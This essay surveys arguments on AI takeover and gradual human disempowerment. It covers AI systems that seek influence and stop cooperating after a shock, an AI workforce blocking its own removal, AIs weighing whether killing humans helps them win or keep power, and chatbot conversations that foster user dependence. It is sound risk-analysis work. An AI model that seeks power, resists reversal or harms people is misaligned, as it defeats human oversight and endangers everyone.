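Let g be the number of further points of influence people lose for each point they have already lost. An initial loss of 5 points then grows to 10 if g is 0.5 and to 50 if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the loss continues until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that every link in this feedback loop exists, but they don't estimate how strong the loop is. If the links are weak, the loop would leave people worse off without disempowering them.

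### Why the loss might be permanent and existential

Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies lose their force once nobody needs the people taking part, even if no AI has seized power. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible mainly because AI would weaken these remedies while creating the need for them. Those who refused to automate would also lose ground to those who automated, and economic growth could hide the problem until late. By then, markets and laws might have become too complex for people to manage without AI.

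Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a further reason to expect permanence in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop them from reversing the decision. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose a reversal. This is a stronger reason, but it assumes that the AI systems want to keep their position, which Kulveit and colleagues don't need to assume.

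Without a ruler who wants to stay in power, there might be nobody to block a recovery, but there would also be nobody to overthrow or bargain with. Neither argument is enough to estimate the yearly chance of recovery, on which permanence depends.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for calling the result existential. Following Ord, they say that humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose, even if nobody's quality of life fell. They also argue that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish, so a permanent and global loss of influence could end in extinction. As in the custodian case, the first reason depends on how much self-government matters, or on what the AI systems do with the world's resources. Kulveit and colleagues imagine vast computing facilities performing calculations that matter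 to no human, but they give little argument that this would happen rather than something better.

In 2024 the researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Few forecasters give a figure near that high. A count of deaths would include this outcome, but a count limited to deaths from pathogens and nuclear weapons would miss most of it.

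### Christiano's two endings

Christiano published a similar story in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), two years before the interview and more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. He divides the story into two parts.

In the slow part, AI makes people much better at achieving goals they can easily measure, such as persuading voters, but less so at goals that are hard to measure, such as helping voters work out what is true. Police forces lower the number of reported crimes by discouraging complaints. Investors' shares keep rising in value, but when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People notice these failures and correct them for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

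The other part is more violent. Training rewards good behaviour, and behaving well is a good way to gain influence, so training may produce some AI systems that want influence. These systems stay helpful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes it impossible to recover from a mass failure, and then they stop cooperating. Christiano also allows for a quiet version, in which generals give an order one day and nothing happens.

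Unlike Gradual Disempowerment, his story assumes that developers fail at "intent alignment", which means making AI systems that try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeeded at this.

In the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that a slow decline could last. If people have AI systems that are fairly well aligned, he argued, they'll use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If they can no longer do that, they'll soon lose nearly all control of the future. He complained that the essay could lead readers to imagine a world without robot armies, as a Vox journalist already had. Christiano accepted that a robot takeover would follow fairly soon, perhaps within about a year, but he still thought the failure came earlier, while people could have changed course. He also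 said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

This exchange matters for the weapons objection because, if a gradual decline usually ends with AI systems controlling the armies, it may not stay peaceful. A critic could then fairly ask whether its last stage belongs with takeovers by force. Shulman also imagined a lasting division in which AI systems had taken over some countries while humans still controlled others, so humanity as a whole would not be disempowered.

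### Kasirzadeh's collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its potential, such as a misaligned superintelligence seizing the world's resources. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

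She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated video has ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people distrust the authorities too much to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

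The story ends in ruin with no AI system in charge, so it is a poor example of lasting rule by AI, even though it starts with many of the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some of its dangers, such as the wars and AI-assisted bioterrorism, could also be counted under other headings in a risk budget.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated. The pandemic showed how quickly a shock can spread, but most economies were growing again within a year or two, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

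| Account | Do AI systems pursue unintended goals? | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not necessarily | People lose influence over their institutions and may or may not survive. |
| Christiano, slow part | Yes, they pursue measurable substitutes for what people want. | People lose influence, perhaps shortly before a takeover by force. |
| Christiano, violent part | Yes, some of them seek influence. | AI systems hold power after a breakdown or a quiet refusal to obey. |
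| Kasirzadeh | Not necessarily | Civilisation collapses and no AI system rules. |

### What present evidence can show

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and their part in producing popular media and drafting laws. Labour's steady 60% share is a baseline, since the figures date from 2024 or earlier, before AI could have changed them much.

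Familiar statistics are only indirect evidence about whether people are gradually losing control. More firms could use AI while people still made every important decision in them. Falling employment in jobs exposed to AI would be more direct evidence, but workers may find other jobs, and firms cut staff for many reasons. If AI systems did most of the work in AI research, progress might speed up while people still chose the goals and could still stop the work. None of these changes would show that citizens had lost influence over their government, or that they couldn't recover it.

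Records of chatbot use give a more direct view of individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using a tool that summarises conversations without exposing users' data. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic.

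They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They looked for conversations that could push a user in any of these directions. The most common severe problem was the potential to seriously distort the user's view of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or at most 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health than in those about technical subjects.

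Some users asked for romantic messages to send word for word, apparently sent them, and came back for the next instruction, in conversations that ran to 50 or 100 exchanges. Some who sent messages the chatbot had drafted later regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

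The study measures *potential* disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to do or what they truly value. It covers one company's consumer product, so it has no data on state institutions such as armies or tax offices. More fundamentally, it does not measure loss of influence over society. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values. Well-informed, clear-headed people under complete AI rule could therefore count as empowered.

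The study suggests that before AI systems replace people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work reflects the users' values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work could drift away from what people want. The study doesn't test this. Its most useful finding for the larger argument may be that, judging by their ratings, people sometimes prefer conversations that threaten their independence. Competition to please users could then make the problem worse without anyone intending it.

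### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. But people have resisted automation before. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly for protection against AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt AI training data. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

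He also doubts the process would be uniform. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment tightly. Within countries, he imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people it has harmed.

Jedlička's main proposal is the idea of a "social singularity". In most accounts, the technological singularity is a point at which AI advances so far that society changes abruptly. He argues that the expectation of such a point could change politics enough to redirect or stop AI before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail cause its failure by withdrawing their money. With AI, however, widespread belief in a warning might prevent the outcome it predicts.

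This is a serious gap in the gradual accounts, but it's smaller than Jedlička suggests. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership, but argue that such measures would mostly buy time. Companies would profit by evading them, and countries that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind countries that didn't. They also expect AI-equipped police to stop unrest before it becomes effective. Christiano likewise predicted popular movements for reform, but expected them to be mostly misdirected, and expected any states that held AI back to soon fall behind economically and militarily.

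The historical cases are better evidence for Jedlička's claim that people will resist than for the hope that resistance will work. Power looms and threshing machines spread despite the revolts against them. He concedes that the direct effects of those revolts were often brief, that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

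In the feedback loop, resistance reduces g. Suppose g would be 0.9 without resistance, and strikes, laws and boycotts bring it down to 0.6. The initial 5-point loss then grows to 12.5 points instead of 50. If g would otherwise have been 1.5, the same resistance only lowers it to 1.2, and people still lose all their influence, just more slowly. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that resistance has some effect, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to keep g below 1.

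Timing probably matters more than the amount of resistance. A strike by programmers or drivers is most effective while employers still need them, which is also when the danger looks most remote. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest if people become alarmed early, as his social singularity requires. Open conflict would also make a bloodless outcome less likely. A civil war over AI might stop the loss of control, or it might kill many people and leave AI-run armies in charge.

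### Would owning the AI protect people?

Another objection is that humans would own the AI systems, so the income would go to humans even if wages disappeared. A retired person with a good pension can live well without working. If everyone held shares in AI companies, or if governments taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, people could keep their spending power and with it much of their influence over the economy.

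Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable but doubt that it would preserve their influence. Public payments make citizens dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less, and a government can reduce the payments. Courts and police may also do less to protect the property of people who no longer matter to the state. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth at the start. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, though, so the example suggests that ownership protects comfort better than power.

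Ownership could also become a formality. In Christiano's version, shareholders have legal rights over firms they no longer understand, and they get all their information from advisers who manage them. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems could also, in effect, own themselves.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people start with 90% of the world's wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while AI systems control the other 10% and it grows by 20% a year. After 30 years people are more than four times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen from 90% to 14%. This happens only if the fastest-growing assets leave human ownership. If people own and control the AI firms, their share doesn't fall, and the objection holds against the claim that humanity as a whole loses control.

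Most people could lose their influence even if shareholders kept real control of the AI firms. Wealth is very unequal, and a small number of shareholders could dominate everyone else, though this would be rule by humans through obedient AI.

### Would loyal AI protect people?

Perhaps everyone could have an AI system that defended their interests. It could warn them about harmful laws, negotiate for them and explain what was happening. Shulman's comment about people using fairly well aligned AI to repair the damage relies on a similar hope.

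Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system can do exactly what its user wants while the overall result harms everybody. For example, 20 companies might each gain 10 by replacing their staff, while each replacement costs every other company 1 because the dismissed workers stop buying things. A loyal AI adviser would tell its company to automate, since the company gains 10 whatever the others do. If all 20 follow this advice, each gains 10 but loses 19, leaving it 9 worse off.

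Loyal advisers could also notice this and help the companies agree on a limit. AI might make bargaining much easier, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and remain competitive. This is the best version of the objection, and I don't think they have answered it fully. An agreement would have to include foreign competitors and punish cheating, but people already manage this in some areas without AI.

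Many of the most powerful users of loyal AI would be firms and governments, and a system loyal to a security ministry defends the ministry's interests. Users may also want things that undermine their own independence, as the ratings in the Claude study suggest, and a system that simply satisfies those wants will not protect them. Loyal AI would help people most if they had it early, while they still had money, votes and labour to bargain with.

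### Is it AI risk if no system is misaligned?

A critic might accept all of this but call it a political failure. If every AI system does what its makers and users intend, the fault lies with firms that compete too hard and governments that fail to restrain them. On this view, the danger should be classed with inequality and bad government, and a budget for AI shouldn't cover it.

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI in much the same way that climate change depends on fossil fuels. A petrol engine that works perfectly still warms the planet, and people rightly count the damage as a risk from burning fossil fuels, even though better policies could have prevented it. Firms competed and governments neglected their citizens long before AI existed, but they still needed people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI is the first technology that could end that need across almost all of society,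 so without AI the outcome would not occur.

Whether this outcome is labeled an AI risk still matters to people who estimate or try to reduce the risk. Someone who defines AI risk as the risk from misaligned AI will leave it out, and a perfect technical method for aligning individual systems might not prevent it. A critic can classify it as institutional failure instead of AI risk, but can't claim that estimates of the risk from pathogens and nuclear war already include it.

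It is less clear that the result would be rule *by* AI. AI systems might make most decisions in firms, ministries and armies without sharing any aim, as in the competitive futures that Assadi describes. Humanity would then be as disenfranchised as under AI rule, but no one would be in control.

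## Whether people would stay alive after losing control

People who lost control, whether to AI rulers or to a system that nobody ran, might not survive for long. The reply to the weapons objection depends on most people surviving. If loss of control usually led to mass death within a few years, disempowerment would be a short stage on the way to extinction. Researchers who agree that AI could take control disagree sharply about whether people would survive. They differ over how much an AI would gain by killing people and whether it would care about them even slightly.

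### Why AI in control might kill

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the basic case for expecting AI to kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers only an AI that is truly indifferent to people. Such an AI could use the energy stored in living things. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. An AI that wanted to spread through space could use this energy to start sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. It could also enclose the sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth.

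People might also be a threat to a superintelligence, because humans who had built one could build another. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than making everything secure against a rival. He answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically once cars replaced them. The remaining horses are there because some people like horses.

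Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thought rapid industrial growth would be a more plausible cause of human deaths than a shell around the sun. Human energy use releases about 20 trillion watts of heat, roughly one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If AI-run industry used 600 times as much energy, from fusion or sunlight collected in space, the heat alone would warm the planet by about 6°C. At 6,000 times, the warming would be nearly 50°C. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach the first level in about 9 years and the second in about 13. The warming could kill billions of people even if no AI system intended it.

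For similar reasons, Dung calls extinction the most likely form of permanent disempowerment. A misaligned AI gathering resources could take the space that people live in, and killing everyone would be a simple way to stop them from interfering. Dung also finds it hard to think of a plausible reason why an AI that didn't need human labour would keep powerless people alive. He limits this conclusion to misaligned AI that disempowers people as a means to its goals, so it doesn't cover gradual displacement. Even for takeovers, much depends on whether an AI would have a reason to spare people, and Christiano suggests it might, because sparing them would take almost none of its resources.

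### The price of sparing people

Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have, mostly by letting it expand sooner. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay industrial growth by something more like a month than a year. If galaxies drift out of reach over around ten billion years, a month's delay loses about one in a hundred billion of them, which is within his range. He treated the energy in the biosphere as negligible. He also thought that a powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to make itself almost perfectly safe from people.

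A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Christiano pointed out that humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that keeping people alive would take well below a billionth of an AI's resources. Preserving the Earth would take the most, and sheltering people while industry ruins the planet would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. An AI with a very slight concern for people might therefore choose an option that takes fewer resources. Soares says that most people would regard the destruction of their bodies as death, even if a copy of their brain ran later.

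These estimates of what an AI would give up by keeping people alive assume that it is already secure and in no hurry. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought conflict among AI systems was the most likely cause. Industrialising a few days faster adds almost nothing to what AI systems as a whole will eventually own, but it can give one of them a much larger share. A weak AI might also need to kill or threaten people to win, and some AI systems might want the Earth for something else.

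Soares doesn't expect long contests over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he's right, Christiano's main reason to expect deaths no longer applies, and survival depends almost entirely on whether the winner cares about people. If Christiano is right that AI systems may compete, competition might prevent an AI that cared about people from acting on that concern.

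### Would AI care even slightly?

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reproduces a longer exchange between the two men on this question. Christiano defines kindness as a willingness to use a small amount of resources to help existing weak creatures get what they want. He thinks humans collectively use more than a millionth of their resources on this. Humans are also the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind. AI systems learn partly by imitating people, in settings where kindness to people is rewarded.

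He did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become smarter. If kindness were a serious disadvantage in that training, it would eventually disappear.

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about the preferences of weak creatures, and that most of them would go badly for humans. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Humans who met a young alien species might teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano thought that ordinary people would notice if the creatures they were helping regarded the help as murder, and would try something else. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards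 the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit its own preferences. Most people could then stay alive, but their lives might be very different from those of a chimpanzee in a well-guarded reserve.

Oliver Habryka, another participant, expected an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI became more powerful and reflected on it. An AI that at first cared about humans might come to prefer some idealised version of them. Christiano doubted that humans would abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they had long enough to think, and saw the question as being about human nature as much as about AI.

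In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter argues that an AI that slightly valued human survival might still give it up for one more galaxy. The commenter compares this to someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and who would buy only peaches rather than devote 1% of the pantry to apples. Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of caring that sets aside a small share of one's resources, however large the total. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

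The small share of resources needed to keep people alive therefore protects them only if AI systems divide their resources among several aims. An AI that put every resource to its single best use would give people nothing, even if they needed only a trillionth of what it had. Dung argues that if AI minds turn out to be a messy mixture of drives, nobody can predict their goals, and few possible goals involve human wellbeing. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because a mind with many separate preferences has more chances to include a little kindness. Since people would need so little, one such preference might be enough, which seems to favour Christiano, though he has only one species to generalise from.

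### Payment from others

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests it might one day meet aliens who wanted humans to survive. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In Christiano's example, people who had kept control of their own AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

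Whether trade would lead AI systems to spare people is the most speculative part of the debate. Habryka notes that humans can offer such a deal only if they had some chance of keeping control. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that trading partners might want a frozen copy of humanity or a zoo. One reader of Redwood Research's version gives about a 1% chance that training would make AI care enough to spare people, and a 5–10% chance that the prospect of dealing with aliens would do so. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimates about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons, and about a 75% chance that trade would give them enough incentive. The 75% estimate assumes that they take acausal trade seriously and that nobody offers more for a different outcome.

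### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of living people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He also counts some changes as death, such as rewiring people's brains without their consent until they are effectively different people. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

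| Cause of death after or during takeover | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or remake them | 8% | 4% |
| Killing that helps AI win or keep power | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction.

His figure for industrial growth starts with an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He thinks there is a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough, because the AI systems are impatient, compete too fiercely, or never get round to a tiny priority. That leaves

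0.85 × 0.8 = 68%,

which he rounds to 70%. He then raises the chance of survival a little, because some AI systems might care a great deal or might not want rapid growth.

If the three causes are independent, the chance that none of them leads to extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then about 22%, close to his estimate of 25%. He estimates that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of takeovers. This adds 26 percentage points, so on average about half of all people die in a takeover. In the later comment he raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people to about 35%.

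Greenblatt expects killing during a takeover to be limited, partly because human coups usually kill few people and bloodshed can provoke a stronger response. Several commenters object that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, which an AI wouldn't need. Bales's doubts about the Goldilocks zone support this objection. Greenblatt answers that an AI could gain power slowly, and that mass killing early on would only add risk. That seems right for an AI that can safely wait, but not for one that might be shut down or overtaken by a rival if it waits.

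Greenblatt's numbers are compatible with anywhere from none to roughly half of all takeovers happening without mass killing. If about 35% of people die on average when there is no extinction, every such takeover might kill about a third of humanity, or nearly two-thirds of them might kill almost nobody while the rest kill almost everyone.

### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin argues that AI would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He expects that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

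The comparison with airliners is weaker than the point about defences. A crash subjects all the passengers to much the same forces within seconds, whereas a global disaster affects regions differently and over years. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans and then subsided. But a threatened AI, unlike a plague, might have a reason to kill the survivors.

Levin gives a 29% chance that AI drives humanity extinct or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If AI takes over, he expects around 89% of people to die on average.

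The first three percentages can't be conditional on takeover. If the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, average deaths across all three are about

0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 33%.

Levin's 89% is 33% divided by 37%, the sum of his 29% and 8%. The three percentages therefore cover all futures, and he gets 89% by counting every future in which AI kills fewer than 1% of people as one without a takeover. On this reading, the chance of extinction or near-extinction given takeover is 29 ÷ 37, or about 78%, roughly three times Greenblatt's 25%.

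Levin's calculation thus excludes a takeover that kills almost nobody, though his arguments don't rule one out. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of this kind, average deaths given takeover would fall from 89% to about 70%. In his figures, whether few people or nearly everyone dies depends mostly on whether a takeover happens.

### Dying without anyone in charge

If people lose control gradually, they could die without anyone deciding that they should. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who have lost enough influence may be unable even to keep themselves alive. They worry about rising land and energy prices, and that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. Markets might stop supplying resource-intensive goods that only people buy, starting with the most expensive. Food could become hard to get while entertainment, which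 mostly needs computation, stayed cheap and abundant.

People could become unable to afford necessities so slowly that the change looks harmless at first. For example, someone might receive $20,000 a year and spend $5,000 on necessities. If their income grows by 3% a year and the price of necessities by 8%, necessities will take up the whole income after about 29 years. The person would seem comfortable for most of that time.

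The low cost of sparing people is less reassuring here than after a takeover, because someone would have to collect the money and spend it on them. Feeding and housing eight billion people at $5,000 each would cost $40 trillion, about a third of what the world now produces but only 0.03% of an economy 1,000 times larger. Even if scarce land raised the cost tenfold, it would still be under 1%. A government that continued to tax and spend for this purpose could keep everyone alive indefinitely. Without one, any firm that paid voluntarily would be at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't, even if all of them would have accepted a small common tax. Kulveit and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that extinction could follow than that it would.

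After a takeover, the danger to people seems greatest in the first years, while AI systems still treat them as a threat and industry is growing on Earth. Greenblatt notes that once AI systems had spread through space, giving humans a whole star would take a negligible share of their resources. People who survived the first few decades might survive for a very long time, but only as long as AI systems allowed it. In a gradual decline, the danger could instead grow as people owned less and mattered less.

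### Deaths that need no weapon

A critic could argue, following Levin or Dung, that disempowerment without mass killing would hardly ever happen. That would seriously weaken the reply's first premise, at least for takeovers, but it wouldn't show that AI can destroy humanity only through known weapons. If AI-run industry heated the planet until crops failed, people would starve, and better vaccines or fewer missiles would not save them. They would die because humans had lost control, since people who still had control would have shut the factories down.

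Greenblatt estimates that industrial growth accounts for 15 of the roughly 24 percentage points of extinction risk, or about 60%. The critic has a stronger case on killing during a takeover, because deaths from a pandemic or nuclear war belong under biological or nuclear risk. Greenblatt mentions pandemics as one means, and a commenter suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking military communications. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

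Levin's claim that people would fight back also helps the critic, because an AI might need a plague to defeat them before its industry could ruin the planet. Whether it would need one depends on what it already controlled. If AI systems already ran the police, the armies and the power grid, people would have little to fight with, and the AI systems could keep building.

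## Whether losing control is as bad as extinction

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human extinction and human disempowerment as separate catastrophes. The reply to the weapons objection works only if the two are comparably bad, even when most people survive and some live well. Whether they are depends much more on ethics than on forecasts about AI.

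### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for concern about misaligned AI into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first is that by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand what it takes to gain power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy (65%). The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them (80%). The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%). The fourth is that some of the systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%), and the sixth is that this loss will be an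 existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these gives about 5%, though in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He admits he hasn't thought very much about the last premise. He loosely follows Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. He is concerned only with *unintentional* loss of power. He writes that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but that people should choose it knowingly.

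Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers to give their own probabilities. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put the last premise at 50%. Another reviewer, answering the same questions, put it at 75%.

These figures cover takeovers that kill everyone as well as those that people survive. Suppose that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, and that extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe. If x is the chance that a takeover with survivors also counts, Carlsmith's figure implies

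0.25 + 0.75x = 0.95,

so x is about 93%. The same calculation for the reviewers gives much lower figures.

| | Any permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Disempowerment with survivors is one | Total risk by 2070, using Carlsmith's other five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 95% | 93% | 5.1% |
| The other reviewer | 75% | 67% | 4.1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 50% | 33% | 2.7% |

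The last premise therefore has a modest effect on Carlsmith's total but a large one on the reply to the weapons objection, which relies entirely on the cases with survivors. Aschenbrenner's total is about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, though mostly because he doubts that such AI will arrive by 2070 and that people would fail to stop it.

### Why the reviewers disagreed

Aschenbrenner expects people to fight and defeat an AI system with terrible goals, so the systems that do take over would mostly be ones that few people minded. His example is an AI that maximises actual economic output, instead of falsifying the statistics, but might neglect opera. He compares such a takeover to an election win by a party one dislikes.

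Carlsmith replies that in most cases where his first five premises hold, people would have wanted to stop the process but been unable to. He also doubts that the world would stay pleasant if a powerful system maximized output. Output and welfare rise together today, but an AI system could raise output enormously through machines that produce goods for other machines.

Aschenbrenner's 50% doesn't depend much on these mild takeovers, because he had mostly left them out at the previous step, where he gave 20% instead of Carlsmith's 40%. It depends more on his second reason, that AI might have better values than people. Evolution is a crude process, but it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so he asks why training couldn't do the same for AI. He adds that a more intelligent AI seems more likely to know what is right.

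In response, Carlsmith says he thinks a system trained to maximise clicks on a website wouldn't end up with anything like human morality, even if it became more intelligent. A program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets cleverer. In his view, the values that people ought to pursue depend closely on what humans happen to care about, and misaligned AI systems have no reason to share those values.

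The chess program is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings morality. The example of clicks is less convincing, because AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing before being trained for particular tasks, and they may pick up some human concerns. Partial overlap with human values is therefore more likely than the example suggests, but it may not cover the things that matter most.

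### Who directs the resources

Carlsmith told the second reviewer that, besides killing or persecution, he has in mind cases where people lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on the cosmic scale that he thinks would otherwise have been possible. If things go wrong, he wrote, humans will have very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future. A person's resource-weighted influence is proportional to the share of the world's resources they direct, so a contented village in an empire run by others has almost none.

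The argument from resources is easier to assess with symbols. Measure value as a fraction of the best achievable future, and let extinction with nothing worthwhile afterwards count as zero. Let u be the value humanity would achieve if it kept control, and a the value AI systems would achieve with the same resources. Let h be the share of resources that people keep, and assume they use it as well as they would have used the whole. The badness of disempowerment as a fraction of the badness of extinction, which is the s of the original argument, is then

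s = [u − (h × u + (1 − h) × a)] / u = (1 − h) × (1 − a/u).

If people kept the sun and all its planets while AI systems took the rest of the Milky Way, h would be around one in 100 billion. The formula then reduces to approximately 1 − a/u, so the result depends almost entirely on how well AI systems would use everything else, and the survivors' comfort barely affects it. If AI systems achieved half of what people would have achieved, disempowerment would be half as bad as extinction. If they achieved nothing, it would be almost exactly as bad as extinction.

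In one of Carlsmith's examples, several very powerful but unconscious AI systems each try to maximise the clicks on a different website. They keep one another in check, so none of them rules the world, but no human institution can compete with any of them. They use matter and energy across a vast region to produce clicks that nobody enjoys. This achieves nothing of value, though it need not cause any suffering.

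According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), only a narrow range of the likely futures captures most of the achievable value, but this doesn't make a great future very improbable. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The comparison favours human control, since people could at least aim at a good future, while an AI system with unrelated goals would reach one only by luck. Evolution produced wings without aiming at them, because flying helped animals survive. For AI systems to produce a good future without aiming at it, competition among them would have to reward it in a similar way, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

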